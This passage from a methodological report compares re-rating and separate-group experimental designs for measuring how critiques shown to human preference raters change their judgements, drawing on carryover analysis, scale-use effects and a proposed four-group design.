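Re-rating has the smaller error only if its squared bias is less than the difference, 0.0047, so the bias must be below about 0.07 standard deviations. That is 0.1 points on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, or about 3.4 percentage points for choices between two closely matched answers.

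This limit changes little under other assumptions or designs. The calculation treats all the noise as new at each rating, but if re-rating had no variance, the limit would rise only to 0.071. It would be 0.065 if the re-raters judged ten items each, so that both designs collected 3,760 ratings, and also 0.065 for assignment by judgement, where the bias comes from carryover.

Recruiting more raters reduces the variance of both designs but does not change the bias, so separate groups are better for large experiments. With N raters, separate groups have 0.88/N more variance, so their mean squared error is smaller once N exceeds 0.88 divided by the squared bias. The table applies this to an exposure effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

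| Share of the effect that re-rating misses | Bias | Separate groups are better above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 2,200 raters |
| 20% | 0.04 | 550 raters |
| 40% | 0.08 | 138 raters |
| 60% | 0.12 | 61 raters |

The loss was about 20% in the political surveys, and the radiologists' figures suggest about 60%. With 188 raters, re-rating would be better than separate groups if preference raters behaved like the survey respondents, but not if they behaved like the radiologists. The number of raters above which separate groups are better also depends on the size of the effect. The 15-point effect in the path example is about 0.3 standard deviations, so a 20% loss would be a bias of 0.06 standard deviations, and separate groups would be better above 244 raters.

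Calibration items make separate groups more competitive with re-rating. With 188 raters, ten calibration items reduce the variance of the separate-groups estimate from 0.0051 to 0.0021. Re-rating then has the smaller error only if its bias is below 0.04, down from 0.07 without the items. If re-rating underestimates an effect of 0.2 by 20%, the two designs are equally good.

Re-rating can have a lower mean squared error than separate groups and still give a misleading confidence interval. With 188 raters and a bias of 0.04, its mean squared error is less than half that of separate groups without calibration. But the bias is almost twice the reported standard error of 0.021, so the 95% interval would contain the true exposure effect only about half the time. At the point where the two designs have equal mean squared error, the interval would contain it about 9% of the time. A developer who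 chooses re-rating because it costs less should therefore report the result as an updating effect and treat it as only a rough guide to the exposure effect.

### The dispute over within-subject designs

Economists and political scientists have argued over the same trade-off in the broader class of experiments in which each person experiences both conditions. Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn saw merits in both approaches in 2012. List is stricter. He reports that separate groups can need four to eight times as many people for the same power, but says researchers should never put power ahead of internal validity, which requires the estimate to match the causal effect they set out to measure.

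One of List's examples is an experiment by Gneezy on how people judge lies. A car salesman lies about a car's condition, and the repairs cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000. Of the people who read only the $250 version, 36% called the lie very unfair, compared with 18% of those who read both versions, presumably because the $250 lie looked mild beside the $1,000 one. List calls such a design "overt", because participants can see what the experimenter is varying. His sports-card study was a "stealth" design, since the dealers didn't know that two of their customers were part of an experiment. He recommends a stealth design whenever one is possible and great care otherwise.

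Asking raters to rate again after they see a critique is about as overt as a design can be. A longer gap between the ratings would make it less overt, but List's example shows that it can also make changes harder to interpret. Shoppers on a grocery website were willing to pay about €16 to offset a tonne of carbon dioxide. In a survey 10 to 11 months later, the average answer was €200. The survey asked about hypothetical payments, attitudes may have changed in the meantime, and the researcher couldn't match the answers to the original purchases. A developer who waited several months before asking for a second rating would have a similar problem, because raters would have forgotten their first answers but might also have become better at rating.

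Randomising critiques separately for each judgement can come closer to a stealth design, because raters may not notice an experiment if the rating tool normally shows critiques on some items and not on others. But what they learn from one critique can still affect how they rate later items, whereas a dealer learns little from one customer that would change the price for the next.

List suggests varying the order of the conditions and checking whether the effect depends on it. If it doesn't, he considers the assumption of no carryover more credible. In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) examined how much reassurance such a check can give in two-period designs, where half the people get the treatment first and half get it second.

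For critiques, this would mean two equally hard batches of items. Suppose the true exposure effect is −15 points, and raters who have worked with critiques stay a little more alert after the critiques are removed, so that 55% of them prefer the flawed answer when 60% otherwise would.

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who start with critiques | 45% (with) | 55% (without) |
| Raters who start without critiques | 60% (without) | 45% (with) |
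| Estimated effect | −15 | −10 |

The first batch is an ordinary experiment with separate groups and gives the right answer. Averaging the two batches gives −12.5. Liu and Zhang show that, in general, the average is wrong by half of the carryover gap, which is the difference between the two orders in how much the first condition changes the second set of ratings. The gap here is 5 points, so the error is 2.5. If everyone's support for the flawed answer fell by the same amount in the second batch, the gap would be zero and the average would be correct. The design therefore works even with carryover, as long as the carryover is equal on average in both orders.

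Many researchers test whether the carryover gap differs significantly from zero and average the two periods if it doesn't. Liu and Zhang argue against this, using an experiment from the first political-survey study. In it, 453 people said how much they supported government spending on "welfare" or on "assistance to the poor", and later answered again with the other wording. Using both answers cut the standard error from 0.070 to 0.033 points on a three-point scale. With 80% power, the first answers alone could detect a wording effect of 0.20 points, but the carryover test could only detect a gap of at least 0.34. When Liu and Zhang added an artificial gap of 0.20 to the data, the test did not detect it.

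The test is usually weaker than the comparison of first answers, so a study large enough to make the test trustworthy could normally have detected the effect from those first answers alone.

Using the test to choose the analysis also makes the reported uncertainty too small. In simulations based on the same survey, the 95% interval from this procedure contained the true effect 92.4% of the time when there was no carryover gap, and 43.3% of the time when the gap was 0.19 points. Coverage at the larger gap is low partly because the test can fail to detect the gap. Coverage falls short even with no gap because the test tends to reject by chance when the first-period estimate happens to be far off, and the researcher then relies on that estimate. Always averaging the two periods doesn't solve the problem, because when there is a carryover gap, a larger sample only narrows the interval around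 the wrong value.

Liu and Zhang nevertheless endorse within-subject designs. They propose that researchers argue from the subject matter that the gap is small, and then report how large it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. If t is the averaged estimate divided by its standard error, the smallest gap that would remove significance at the 5% level, as a multiple of the estimate, is

2 × (1 − 1.96/|t|).

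For t = 6, the gap would have to be 1.35 times the estimate. In eight papers with significant results, the threshold averaged 1.17 and the estimated gap averaged 0.35, so most of the findings looked safe. The estimated gaps are rough because they come from the same noisy comparison as the test.

An experiment on critiques might be less secure. If it had only just enough raters for 80% power, it would typically have t = 2.8, and a gap of 0.6 times the estimate would be enough to undermine its conclusion. Only carryover that enlarges the estimate threatens the conclusion that critiques have an effect, because it could produce an apparent effect where none exists.

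The analysis also protects only the sign of the effect. That is enough for a political scientist asking whether a message persuades people at all, but a developer who trains on the ratings also needs the size, because the reward model learns something different from 45% support for A than from 48%. List's disagreement with Liu and Zhang is therefore partly about what the estimate is for, and developers have more reason than most to follow List.

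### When the groups use the scale differently

The best-known objection to separate groups comes from the psychologist Michael Birnbaum. In 1999 he asked one group of people to rate how large the number 9 is, on a scale from 1 to 10, and asked another group to rate 221. On average, people rated 9 as larger. He argued that each number brings its own context to mind, so people judge 9 against other single-digit numbers and 221 against other three-digit numbers. If he was right, ratings from different groups may not be comparable even when everyone answers the same question.

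The famous result depends on the scale. In *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with 444 people, some using the original scale and others an unnumbered slider.

| | Mean rating of 9 | Mean rating of 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Original scale, 1 to 10 | 6.10 | 4.51 |
| Slider without numbers (converted to 1 to 10) | 2.61 | 3.79 |

On the original scale, more than half of the people who judged the number 9 answered "9", but people who judged 221 could not answer "221" because the scale did not go that high. In another experiment, with a scale from 1 to 1,000, the mean ratings were about 29 for the number 9 and 218 for 221.

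Leong and colleagues still think Birnbaum's warning is sound, because they found two similar reversals that the scale can't explain. On the slider, a group that saw "9" rated it higher than another group rated "009", though the difference was small (2.43 against 1.94, p = 0.024). The leading zeros probably made people think of three-digit numbers. A group that saw −2 also rated it higher than another group rated 2 (2.37 against 1.58), presumably because −2 made people think of negative numbers. They add that it is hard to predict which items will have this effect.

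Raters in a critique experiment are less exposed to this problem than Birnbaum's participants, because both groups judge the same answers. But the critiques can change what a score means. A rater who reads a critique beside every answer may start to give a 7 only when the critique lists no flaws. Another may see so many serious flaws that they stop deducting a point for a small omission. Some of the fall from 5.6 to 4.9 in OpenAI's summarisation study could reflect such a change of standard rather than a lower opinion of particular answers.

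Whether this is an error depends on how the developer will use the scores. If raters will always have critiques on screen, their changed standard will affect the real data too, so it belongs in the exposure effect. It becomes an error if the developer takes the lower scores as evidence that raters found the answers worse. Putting the same rater in both conditions may not help, because the contrast between conditions can change the standard, as it seems to have done for the $250 lie.

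**Choices between two answers** suffer much less, because a stricter standard applies to both. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the critiques lower both rewards by s, the probability of choosing A becomes

1/(1 + e^−((r_A − s) − (r_B − s))) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

which is the same as before. The rater also has the other answer on the screen as a point of comparison and doesn't need to imagine one.

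This protection is incomplete because many rating forms ask how much better one answer is, and two groups can disagree about what "much better" means just as they can about a 7. They can also disagree about when to declare a tie. A critique about file security may lead raters to give security more weight in both answers, which changes their choices without cancelling out, but this is a real effect of the critique that the developer would want to measure. If the form has to use scores, each rater can score both answers, and the developer can analyse the difference.

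### A design with four groups

A developer who needs both the exposure effect and the updating effect can measure them in one experiment by randomly assigning raters to four groups. The path check example again uses the share of raters who prefer A.

| Group | What its raters do | Share preferring A |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | Rate once without the critique | 60% |
| Critique first | Rate once with the critique in view | 45% |
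| Critique later | Rate, read the critique, rate again | 60%, then 52% |
| Second look | Rate, look again without a critique, rate again | 60%, then 58% |

Each effect defined at the start of this report then has its own comparison.

| Effect | Comparison | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure effect | Critique-first ratings minus first ratings made without a critique | −15 points |
| Updating effect | Change between the two ratings in the critique-later group | −8 |
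| First-rating effect | Second ratings in the critique-later group minus critique-first ratings | +7 |
| Effect of a second look | Change in the second-look group | −2 |
| Effect of the critique once a rating is on record | Change in the critique-later group minus change in the second-look group | −6 |

Pooling first ratings reduces the number of raters this design needs. Raters in the critique-later and second-look groups first judge the items without help, as the no-critique group does, so their first ratings can join the control group. The 188 raters in the worked example could be split into 94 who see the critique first and 94 who don't, with the second half divided into groups of 32, 31 and 31. This would estimate the exposure effect as precisely as the simple two-group experiment. Without pooling, four equal groups would need 94 raters each, or 376 in total.

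The extra work is that 62 raters would each have to rate 20 items a second time. These second ratings are quite informative, because each rater's strictness cancels out when the developer looks at the change between their first and second ratings. With 31 raters in each of the two re-rating groups, the difference between the groups' changes has a standard error of 0.072, which is small enough to detect an effect of 0.2 with about 80% power.

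Whether the first ratings can serve as controls depends on when raters see the critiques. If raters in the critique-later group read each critique immediately after rating the item, they will have seen critiques of earlier items before they rate the next one. They also know that they will get another chance, so they may put less effort into their first rating. The developer should therefore collect all the first ratings before mentioning a second round, then randomly assign raters to get critiques, take a second look without them, or stop. Until then, the three groups have been treated identically, and the no-critique group is mainly a safeguard in case raters find out about the second round early.

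If the developer has to use immediate re-rating because raters will work that way later, only the no-critique group is a clean control. That group needs about 94 raters of its own, which brings the total to about 250. Either way, the developer should decide in advance which ratings to pool. Pooling the first ratings only if they turn out to agree across groups would repeat the mistake that Liu and Zhang describe.

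Randomising people after they have all had the same first experience avoids the carryover gap, because nobody has seen a different condition beforehand. Fourteen of the 33 within-subject papers that Liu and Zhang classified used this design. Liu and Zhang suggest that a shared history may affect all conditions about equally. That is doubtful for critiques because of the first-rating effect, which the critique-first group is meant to measure.

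The two re-rating groups should receive the same instructions apart from the critique. If one group is told that a reviewer has found problems and the other is told only "please check your answers", the comparison will include the effect of being told that there are problems. Both groups could receive the same request to reconsider every item, with the same minimum time before they can submit.

Even this design measures the first-rating effect poorly. Directly comparing the critique-later and critique-first groups gives a standard error of about 0.10, because the comparison is between different people. Subtracting the estimated exposure effect from the estimated updating effect uses the data better and lowers the standard error to 0.083. If the exposure effect is 0.2 and re-rating misses 60% of it, detecting that loss with 80% power would require about 700 raters split in the same proportions.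 Detecting a 20% loss would require about 6,300. A developer who wants to know the exposure effect will therefore do better to measure it directly than to run a re-rating study and try to correct the result.
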